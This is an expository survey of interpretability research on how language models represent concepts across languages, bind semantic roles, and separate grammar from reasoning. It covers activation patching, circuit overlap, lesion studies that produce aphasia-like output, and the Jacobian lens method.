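Earlier experiments tested whether models represent the world at all. After researchers found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT's hidden states, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that language models also hold maps of space and time. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for the spatial map in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In every model, a probe used the hidden states for a city's name to predict its latitude and longitude, and explained 43 to 68 percent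 of the variation among cities it had not seen. But each city appeared under a single name in a fixed phrase, so the result doesn't show whether "Paris" and "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" lead to similar hidden states.

### Moving a hidden state between two translations

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, addressed this question with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Each prompt listed five words with their translations, then a sixth word for the model to translate. The prompt ended just after an opening quotation mark, so if the sixth word was "cloud" and the target language was French, the next token should have been the beginning of "nuage".

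The main experiment used two such prompts. The source prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Dumas and colleagues ran the source prompt and saved the hidden state at the last position after a certain layer. They then ran the target prompt, replaced its hidden state at the last position after the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. They did this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts.

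| Layer of the replacement | The model's most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian ("limone") |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian ("libro") |

Replacing the state in an early layer made no difference, because the saved state did not yet contain anything specific to its task, and later layers could still get the information they needed from the rest of the target prompt. By the middle layers, the saved state contained the output language, Italian, but not the word to translate. The model therefore gave the Italian word for "lemon", which came from the target prompt, although neither prompt contained that task. In the late layers, the saved state contained both the language and the concept of a book.

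The output language and the concept thus enter the hidden state at different layers. The order may depend on the task, since Fierro and colleagues found the reverse when models recalled facts. Two explanations are consistent with the difference in layers. The model might represent the concept of a book separately from any language and then look up the Italian word. Or it might represent a specifically German concept of a book and use a separate mechanism to convert German concepts into Italian ones.

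Averaging distinguishes the two. Dumas and colleagues took hidden states for the same concept from five prompts, in which the word to translate was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. They inserted the average of these states at the French word in the target prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. Suppose each state is the sum of a part c for the concept and a part l for the language. The average is then

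(1/5) × [(c + l₁) + (c + l₂) + … + (c + l₅)] = c + (l₁ + … + l₅)/5

If a model represents a concept the same way in five languages, averaging its representations across them keeps the concept at full strength and reduces each language's own part to a fifth. If the model instead had a separate code for concepts in each language, the average would mix five codes, and a mechanism for converting French concepts into Chinese ones should do badly with it.

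With the average, the model gave the correct Chinese word an even higher probability than with a state from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come simply from smoothing out differences between prompts. One likely reason is that averaging across languages reduces ambiguity. The Spanish "banco" can mean a bank or a bench, but the Russian word for a bank can't mean a bench, so the average favours the meaning the words share. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, which is much larger, and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to handle many languages.

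Dumas and colleagues also inserted states averaged across languages into a prompt that asked for a definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to dictionary entries as those the model wrote when given the word itself, and slightly closer than those it wrote when the inserted state came from one language. Two different operations could therefore use the same representation, as the definition of a concept used here requires. However, the definition test used words that are easy to picture, such as "apple" and "ant". The study did not test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

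### Features that several languages share

A model might carry a concept across languages in a single translation exercise and still process each language mostly separately. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced more of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to stand in for the model's MLPs and represent their computation with 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given text. They then asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

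All three prompts activated many of the same features, including 20 of the 27 in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual. Some features represented smallness and others the idea of an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word for "large".

Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately:

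- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt was in.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language.
- When they replaced the features for the prompt's language, the model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

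These interventions are strong evidence that the shared features affect the answer. But the answer changed only when the synonym features were made about four times as active as they naturally are, which may have pushed the model into an unusual state. Only 10 of the 27 features had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes.

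A broader test compared the features activated by paragraphs on many topics with those activated by their French and Chinese translations, so the result did not depend on a hand-picked example. Overlap was the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If two versions each activated 100 features and shared 50, the overlap would be 50/150, or one third. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

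This pattern makes sense for a system that reads and writes tokens. The first layers have to recognise the words of a particular language and the last layers have to produce them, but much of the processing in between can be the same across languages.

### Copying a meaning and copying its tokens

There is also evidence that, within a single language, models handle meaning and exact wording with partly separate components. Each layer has several attention heads, which can draw on different earlier positions in the text. Researchers had long known that some heads help a model repeat a sequence by copying one token at a time. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) reports others that copy the meaning of an entire word.

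Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens to look for attention heads that carry whole words. "Waxwing", a kind of bird, splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the word follows a string of random tokens, and the model is about to reach it for the second time. A head that copies one token at a time will raise the probability of "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. They tested this by patching each head's output into a run where the first appearance of the word was missing. The heads that raised the probability of the second token tended to attend to the end of the word, where models often store its meaning, while heads that copied single tokens attended to the token they were about to copy.

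The team then removed each type of head from Llama 2 7B by replacing its output with an average value. Without the meaning-copying heads, the model got much worse at translating a list of words or giving their synonyms or antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words with either type removed, presumably because the remaining heads were enough.

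Task difficulty alone can't explain this crossover. It also appeared in two of the three other models, though less clearly in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B and asked it to repeat a literary sentence, it paraphrased the sentence. "In many cases have caught myself" became "I have caught myself many times". A similarly altered Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a piece of Python code, rewrote the loop in a more compact form. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. One patient with the disorder read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

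The damaged models lost the exact wording but kept the meaning and still wrote fluently. A model can therefore retrieve a meaning without retrieving the words that expressed it. This doesn't separate concepts from fluency, because the model still has to use grammar to express the meaning in new words.

### Results that depend on the measurement

Wu and colleagues studied 17 models, which gives some idea of how far such findings generalise. In one test, they looked for neurons that respond most strongly to numbers of a certain size, and checked whether each responded in the same way to digits and number words, such as "17" and "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the correlation between responses to the two forms was typically 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. It was generally lower in the Qwen models, and close to zero in one of them. This suggests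 that models can represent a number's size partly independently of how the number is written, but the degree varies between models.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model uses different neurons for different languages. They found the neurons that mattered most for predicting Chinese text and those that mattered most for English, removed each group, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. If each language relied on its own neurons, removing either group should mainly harm predictions in that group's language.

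Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons did the reverse to a statistically significant degree in only five. Only those five models therefore showed a full double dissociation. Even so, when Wu and colleagues combined the two effects into a single test, the damage fell more heavily on the targeted language in every model.

The asymmetry between the English and Chinese halves reversed when Wu and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were in each language instead of how much they affected predictions. In the nine models they retested this way, the English half was significant in seven, and two Qwen models failed the Chinese half. The weak English half in the original test is therefore weak evidence that models use their English components for Chinese too. The safest conclusion is that most models have some components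 that matter more for one language than another. This is consistent with shared concepts, since a model needs language-specific components to read and write the words.

Wu and colleagues built directions for steering models towards concepts from Chinese and English sentences, some of which described the concept without naming it. Steering seemed to work better in larger models, but this trend came from how they measured it. The trend appeared only when they set the steering strength in raw units, which change each model's hidden states by a different relative amount. It disappeared when they scaled the strength to the size of each model's hidden states and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts, although steering still worked at every model size.

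*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* reports that setting a small core of parameters shared across languages to zero in six models made their hidden states 60 percent worse at predicting the brain activity of people listening to stories in English, Chinese or French. Damage to the parameters for one language mainly affected predictions for its native speakers. But in one model, damaging the core raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from under 7 to almost 3.8 million. The core was evidently necessary for processing language at all, so the worse brain predictions are weak evidence that it contained concepts.

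### Who did what to whom

Even if a model represents cats, dogs and chasing independently of any language, it still needs a way to distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Psychologists call this the binding problem. Suppose a model represents cats as (1, 0) and dogs as (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) whichever animal does the chasing.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that language models solve this by combining each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. In their formula, a hidden state is approximately

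h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a filler, each r is its role, and W and b are fixed numbers that map the result into the model's own space. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), cats as subject become (1, 0, 0, 0) and dogs as object become (0, 0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the animals gives (0, 1, 1, 0), so the two sentences now have different representations.

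McCoy and colleagues tested the formula most thoroughly on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When they replaced the model's hidden states for the input with the formula's approximations, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. When they edited the structure to move "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model usually behaved as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended output 90 percent of the time. In tests on the hidden states of seven models, the formula also worked well above chance for combinations of word and role that the researchers had left out when fitting it. This suggests that the models combine words and roles systematically.

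But the grammatical subject of a sentence isn't always the one who acts. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the subject is the author, but the lawyer does the saving. If a model represents the event independently of wording, its representation of this sentence should be similar to that of "The lawyer saved the author" and different from that of "The author saved the lawyer".

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, compared hidden states in four older models, BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. In all of them, the hidden states for "The lawyer saved the author" were closer to those for "The author saved the lawyer" than to those for "The author was saved by the lawyer". People rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original. The passive adds the words "was" and "by", which may explain part of the difference, so Denning and colleagues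 also tried 12 sentence structures with more varied wording. They trained a classifier to tell from the hidden states whether two sentences had the same roles. On structures it had not seen, it was usually less than 60 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that used one of BERT's attention heads reached 79 percent. That attention head therefore carries information about who did what to whom, but the information has little effect on BERT's hidden states as a whole.

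*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) points to the same conclusion and reports brain scans of 30 people reading 108 sentences. Some pairs contained mostly the same words in different roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For each pair with similar vocabulary, the team measured how similar the brain responses were and how similar several computer representations were, then correlated the two. They did the same with ratings from a separate group of people.

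| Representation of a sentence | Correlation with the brain's language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Language models | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of its meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The language models matched brain activity better than a simple average of words, which ignores order, but worse than representations with explicit roles. However, all the correlations with brain activity were small, and the correlation for people's own ratings was nearly zero. A poor match with these scans is therefore weak evidence that a system has misunderstood a sentence. The language models matched people's ratings almost as well as the representation with a vector for each role did. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the sentences directly, the correlation with people's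 ratings rose to 0.838. They stress that their results do not show that language models fail to represent roles, and they used GPT-4 to label the roles for their best representation.

Some of the disagreement may come from how these studies summarise a sentence. Denning and colleagues used the hidden state at the full stop as the summary for three of their four models. McCoy and colleagues found that hidden states at the full stop mainly record word order. They also found that changing a word's role in GPT-OSS worked much less well if they edited only that word's hidden states. A model seems to spread a sentence's structure over many positions, so a test at one position can miss much of it.

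In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could nevertheless identify who did what from activations at the end of a sentence in three newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their sentences described pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, one of whom treats the other. A probe was 97.5 to 98.9 percent accurate on the pairs of people it had been trained on, but only 28 percent accurate on new pairs. Dawlah and colleagues attribute a score so far below chance to the set-up of the test, but the probe had clearly not found a general direction for the person who acts. When they applied it to the person's own word instead of the end of the sentence, it was 59 to 64 percent accurate on new pairs.

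McCoy and colleagues' formula could explain why the probe did not transfer. In the example with cats and dogs, the difference between subject and object is (1, −1, 0, 0) for cats and (0, 0, 1, −1) for dogs. These directions are perpendicular, so a probe that learned the first would detect nothing about dogs, even though the model combined both animals with the same roles. Assigning one direction to each concept is therefore probably too simple to describe relations between concepts.

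Dawlah and colleagues also tried to read roles from J-space, the hidden states that can be built from a few J-lens word vectors at a time. Their probe was only 57 to 59 percent accurate, slightly worse than with random directions. So someone reading the words that the J-lens finds may be able to tell that a sentence is about deception, but not who is deceiving whom.

Some components also seem to be devoted to roles. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that respond selectively to one role, such as the person who acts. Neurons for that role were important in small models but seemed to interfere in large ones, so larger models may represent it in some other way.

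There is therefore good evidence that models represent simple, concrete concepts independently of wording, and weaker evidence that they do so for whole events. Capable models can usually work out who did what to whom from either an active or a passive sentence, but it is less clear that they then store the event in the same form for both.

### Is English the common format?

Most language models learn from far more English than any other language, so what looks like a shared concept might be a representation of an English word. A model that translated the German "Buch" into the English "book" before producing the Chinese word would also pass the averaging test, since all five languages would lead to the same English word. Dumas and colleagues left English out of the source prompts for that test, but the model could still have translated into English internally.

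Some evidence suggests that models represent concepts through English words. When Wendler and colleagues converted middle-layer hidden states directly into words in 2024, they often got the English word before the word in the output language. The J-lens can also return English words while a model works on a task in Chinese. But these methods must express a hidden state as a word, and the nearest word may be English because English was so common in training. An English readout would be expected whether the model was using an English word or a shared concept most strongly connected to one.

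Lindsey and colleagues' results support the idea that the languages share a concept. Many of the features they found were active in all three languages, and the features for largeness had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the corresponding words in other languages. The model relied more on additional language-specific features to produce a word in French or Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is the default output.

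Changing the training data is a more direct test. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained on different mixtures of languages. All of them developed a space in their middle layers that is shared across languages, whether or not English dominated the mixture. A model therefore doesn't need English as an intermediary between other languages, although one trained mostly on English may still be worse at representing distinctions that English doesn't make.

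## Do grammar and reasoning use different parts of a model?

A model could represent a concept independently of any wording and still depend on the same components for that concept as for grammar. In people, grammar depends on the brain's language network, and Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as the computations this network carries out. If training has divided a language model in the same way, different grammar tasks should share components that reasoning tasks do not need.

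### Units that respond to sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for components specialized for language in 18 models, using the test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network in a scanner. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words. They then selected the 1 percent of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words. A unit is one number in the hidden state after one layer, so Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units. In ten of the models, they set the selected units to zero.

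Undamaged models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the team removed the same number of random units, four of the five models they show still gave the usual ending, and the fifth output text about a lamb. Removing just 0.125 percent of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while removing random units had little effect.

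The language units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, but this does not show that a model can reason without them, because a model that writes "foolfool" would presumably fail any written reasoning test. In an article from EPFL, the team's Swiss university, AlKhamissi treats as an open question whether a model that also takes images could still identify objects or do mathematics without its language units. The team also used similar contrasts to look for units specialised in reasoning and in social inference. They found reasoning units in only three of the ten models and social inference units in four.

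Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, criticise the method. A unit's value is seldom zero when a model runs normally, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model whatever that unit does. A few units in each layer also have values up to 20 times larger than the others, and even storing these values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues mostly found and removed such units.

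This objection is only partly convincing. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a statistic that divides each difference by how much the unit varies, so a unit would not rank highly just because its values are large. But their selection could still contain more of these sensitive units than a random 1 percent would, so random units are a weak control.

### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. Ablation can show that a unit is necessary for a task, but a circuit must also be sufficient for the task when the experimenter disrupts the rest of the model. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks.

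| Competence | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" continues with "are" |
| Formal | Pronoun gender | "Maria said that" continues with "she" |
| Formal | Negative words | "The customer that the managers liked has" continues with "never", not "ever" |
| Formal | Word categories | "Roses are a type of" continues with "flower" |
| Formal | Made-up words | One "trult", two "trults" |
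| Functional | Giving and receiving | Alice and Bob are in a shop, and Alice gives a bottle of water to Bob |
| Functional | Tracking objects | The apple is in Box F, so Box F contains the apple |
| Functional | Coloured objects | Recall the colour of one of several objects on a table |
| Functional | Comparing numbers | A war that began in 1842 ended in a later year |
| Functional | Capitals | "France, whose capital," continues with "Paris" |

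They treated each model as a network of attention heads and MLPs, with connections that carry each component's output to later ones. They paired every prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is". They estimated each connection's importance by multiplying how much its signal changes between the two prompts by how sensitive the model's task score is to that change.

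They then built a circuit from the most important connections. To test it, they ran the model on the normal prompt but replaced the signal on every connection outside the circuit with the signal from the corrupted prompt. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71 percent of a model's connections, and the one for coloured objects contained 3 percent.

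One way to compare two circuits is by their overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have ten connections each and share two, their overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. Another way is to test how well the circuit for one task performs a different task, which Hanna and colleagues call cross-task faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the whole model's score on the new task, m_∅ is its score when every connection carries the corrupted signal, and m_C is its score when only the borrowed circuit carries the normal signal. For subject-verb agreement, the score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. Suppose the whole model scores 0.8 and the fully corrupted one scores −0.8. If the borrowed circuit scores 0.4, then F = 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the score lost to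 corruption. If it scores −0.72, F is 0.05.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The circuits for formal tasks overlap with each other hardly more than they overlap with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues also tested sums written in digits and the copying of random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the circuits for formal tasks, so the wording of the functional tasks does not explain the result.

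By contrast, the cross-task faithfulness results showed that circuits did better on tasks of their own kind. When the team grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

The measures give different results because overlap counts every shared connection equally. In the example with an overlap of 0.11, the two shared connections might be the ones that carry whether the subject is plural. The borrowed circuit could then perform most of the other task, but if the shared connections were minor, it would perform almost none of it. A borrowed circuit can also fail despite high overlap. Two chains of ten connections that share nine have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, yet the one missing connection could make the borrowed circuit useless.

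The overlap also includes parts of the model that every task needs. Each circuit included all of its model's MLPs, and most of the connections common to every task were between MLPs. Excluding these common parts lowered the median overlap only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10.

Cross-task faithfulness is more informative here, because a shared connection matters only if it contributes to both tasks. A value of 0.11 means the circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. The models seem to handle formal tasks somewhat differently from functional ones, but they don't seem to have anything as unified as the brain's language network.

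### Different kinds of agreement

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports more sharing of units between grammar tasks. The team gave seven models correct and incorrect sentences for each of 67 English grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they selected the 1 percent of units whose responses best distinguished correct sentences from incorrect ones. The selection was reliable, since 63 to 95 percent of the units were the same when the team repeated it with different sentences for the same pattern.

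Three kinds of agreement shared more units with each other than with other patterns: agreement between subject and verb ("the actresses stand"), between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these", and between a pronoun and the person it refers to ("Katherine can't help herself"). On average, 15 to 23 percent of the units for one kind were also units for another, compared with 6 to 8 percent for patterns that did not involve agreement. Two random selections of units would share 1 percent.

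Much of the apparent conflict between these figures and the low overlap between circuits comes from how the two teams calculate overlap. Kryvosheieva and colleagues divide the number of shared units by the size of one set, while Hanna and colleagues divide it by the number of distinct units in the two sets. If two sets of 100 units share 20, the first method gives 20 percent and the second gives 20/180, or 0.11. By the second method, the overlap between kinds of agreement is 0.08 to 0.13, no higher than the 0.15 that Hanna and colleagues found for pairs of formal tasks.

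The studies also measured different things, units in one and circuits in the other. The same unit might respond to every kind of agreement but send its signal along different connections depending on the sentence, so units would overlap more than circuits. The formal tasks in the circuit study also include word categories, which have little to do with agreement.

The two studies agree on the larger question. No unit in any of the seven models was in the top 1 percent for all 67 patterns, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general-purpose grammar units. The strength of their evidence that the selected units affect behaviour varies between models. Setting the units for a pattern to zero lowered accuracy on that pattern by 7.6 percent on average, compared with 1.7 percent for random units. The average drop was 20.9 percent in Gemma but 0.8 percent in DeepSeek.

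Some agreement units may respond to anything unexpected in a sentence. When the team swapped nouns or verbs to change a sentence's meaning while keeping it grammatical, the units that responded to the swap overlapped by 13 percent with the agreement units. Different kinds of agreement overlap with each other only slightly more than this.

### Aphasia-like speech in damaged models

People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. If damaging one part of a model produced the first pattern and damaging another part produced the second, the model would seem to handle grammar and content with different components.

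*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such damage in 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Pythia and Qwen3.5 families. The models told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, as patients and healthy people had done for a database called AphasiaBank. The researchers trained a classifier on these human transcripts and on 259 examples of garbled machine output, such as endless repetition. The classifier then estimated the probability that a new text showed healthy speech, each of several types of aphasia, or machine breakdown.

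The search program disabled the attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how closely the resulting answer resembled the target type. It then went down the ranking, adding heads to the disabled set until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50 percent. Finally, it restored as many heads as it could without the probability falling below that level.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, which covered every combination of seven older models, two stories and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. With the four Qwen3.5 models included, it succeeded in 54 of 66. In the remaining settings, the models produced machine breakdown instead.

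After 101 of its attention heads were disabled, Llama-2-13B-chat still answered that it knew the Cinderella story, but its version was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Pythia-1B produced Wernicke-like sentences with only 13 heads disabled, such as "We have been on our own with each other than what they do". The researchers also steered undamaged models, using the average difference between hidden states for patients' transcripts and for healthy people's. When steered towards Wernicke's aphasia, Qwen3.5-9B told a fluent but irrelevant Cinderella story.

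The classifier correctly identified only 42 of 92 transcripts from people with Wernicke's aphasia when tested on transcripts it had not been trained on. It also classed the sandwich answer "You have to ask for it!" as Broca-like, although this is a complete sentence. Even so, human experts agreed with its labels for 90 percent of the damaged models' answers.

The two types also overlapped heavily, which is a more serious problem for a division between grammar and content. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and story typically shared 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times as many as expected by chance. If disabling a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. The two steering directions were also similar, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 means identical.

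The targeted type also rarely appeared in answers to other prompts. Lesions meant to cause Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced it in only 1 of 184 answers, although the models' language was still worse than before. Steering worked better. Excluding answers that had broken down completely, experts recognised the intended type in about two thirds of the answers to new prompts. The search therefore seems to have found combinations of heads whose loss makes one particular answer look aphasic, rather than components that handle grammar or content in general.

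The damage also impaired knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about world history, where guessing would score 25 percent, the Llama 2 models scored around 70 percent before the damage and 20 to 27 percent after it. The Qwen3.5 models fell from between 65 and 91 percent to between 21 and 53 percent. The GPT-2 and Pythia models scored close to chance even before the damage, so their scores could not show much loss.

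These results do not prove that the models lost the facts, because a damaged model might be unable to read the question or select a letter, just as a person with severe aphasia might fail a written history exam. Researchers used pictures to show that S.A. and P.R., the two men with global aphasia, still understood events, but they cannot test a text-only model this way.

### Do the errors resemble human aphasia?

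In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll and colleagues set parts of several models' parameter matrices to zero and assessed the results with a set of text-based aphasia tests. They reached a more sceptical conclusion, that the mix of errors did not really resemble human aphasia and that language models and brains are organised differently.

Other researchers see a closer match with human aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that disabling groups of neurons, or whole experts in mixture-of-experts models, produces recognisable clinical types of aphasia. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that models that process images, when damaged, make many of the same picture-naming errors as stroke survivors. The main exception was saying a real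 word that sounds like the right one, an error much rarer in the models than in the patients who make it most often.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide that an output is aphasic. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tests an earlier method that assigned damaged models to types of aphasia based on how closely their text resembled patients' speech. The new classifier labelled 35 of 47 answers from that method as machine breakdown. The earlier method had also matched an undamaged Pythia model's Cinderella story to Broca's aphasia.

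Roll and colleagues' reading fits the evidence from continuous speech better. A person's type of aphasia affects their speech on any topic, while the types found by disabling heads mostly disappeared when the prompt changed. The picture-naming results are better evidence that different parts of a model do different jobs. Damage to early layers stopped the model from answering, damage to middle layers led to errors of meaning, and damage to late layers led to made-up words. We would expect this order if a model works out what to express before it selects the tokens.

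### A crossover in larger models

The clearest evidence for separate components comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 46 tasks. The tasks involved language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning or social reasoning. The models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, making them much larger than those in the circuit study.

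For each task, they found the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons that contributed most to the correct answer, using an estimate similar to the one Hanna and colleagues used for connections. Then, while the model did a different task, they disrupted these neurons by replacing their values with those from a prompt with a different answer, such as "130 − 129 =" in place of "132 − 129 =".

| Source of the disrupted neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Drop in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
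|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is the crossover that a double dissociation requires, so task difficulty alone cannot explain it. In the models' written answers, too, disrupting language neurons caused grammatical errors but left most of the reasoning intact, while disrupting physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

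Swapping values may not remove grammar from a reasoning task. The two subtraction problems have the same form, so a neuron that tracks form would have nearly the same value for both, and the swap would barely change its contribution. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average values, which makes it less likely that this problem explains the swapping results.

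Vocabulary might also explain why the three kinds of reasoning use different neurons, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. To check this, the team examined GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 used different neurons for language than for the other tasks, but it did not use different neurons for each kind of reasoning. This suggests that the divisions between kinds of reasoning depend on the ability to reason and not only on the topic of the prompt.

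The double dissociation is still partial. Han and colleagues selected only the most influential neurons and measured their influence at the last token before the answer. Tasks could use separate neurons at that point and still share much of the earlier processing. Hanna and colleagues had to include far more of a model to preserve 85 percent of its performance, and at that scale they found components common to every task. The range of language tasks was also narrow. Five of the eight tested agreement, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues found to be unusually unified, and other kinds of grammar might have overlapped more with reasoning.

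Separating grammar from reasoning also differs from separating fluency from concepts. Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues treat word categories as a language task, although knowing that roses are flowers or that sapphires are gems involves concepts. In the circuit study, the word-category circuit grouped with the object-tracking circuits when compared by overlap, but with the grammar circuits when compared by cross-task faithfulness. A more direct test would suppress a concept such as "flower" and check whether many tasks that depend on it fail while the model still writes grammatically.

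## What a model can still do when its active concepts are suppressed

In July 2026, Anthropic published the experiment that comes closest to testing whether a language model can stay fluent when its concepts are suppressed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a way to list the concepts active in a model as it reads or writes, then removed those concepts while the model worked on fourteen tasks. The model still wrote fluently, judged grammar and answered multiple-choice questions, but it could hardly reason through an unstated step and became much worse at translating and writing sonnets. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, and the team checked key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

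### From a hidden state to a list of words

The method, called the Jacobian lens (J-lens), starts from a small change to a hidden state. Let h(ℓ, t) be the hidden state after layer ℓ at position t. If an experimenter adds a short list of small numbers δ to it, the remaining layers pass the change on. The last hidden state at the same position or a later one, t′, then changes by approximately

Δh(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

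The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table showing how each number in the earlier state affects each number in the last state.

The Jacobian varies from text to text, because later layers use the same information in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over every position t and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

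The last step uses the output matrix W, which contains the model's stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

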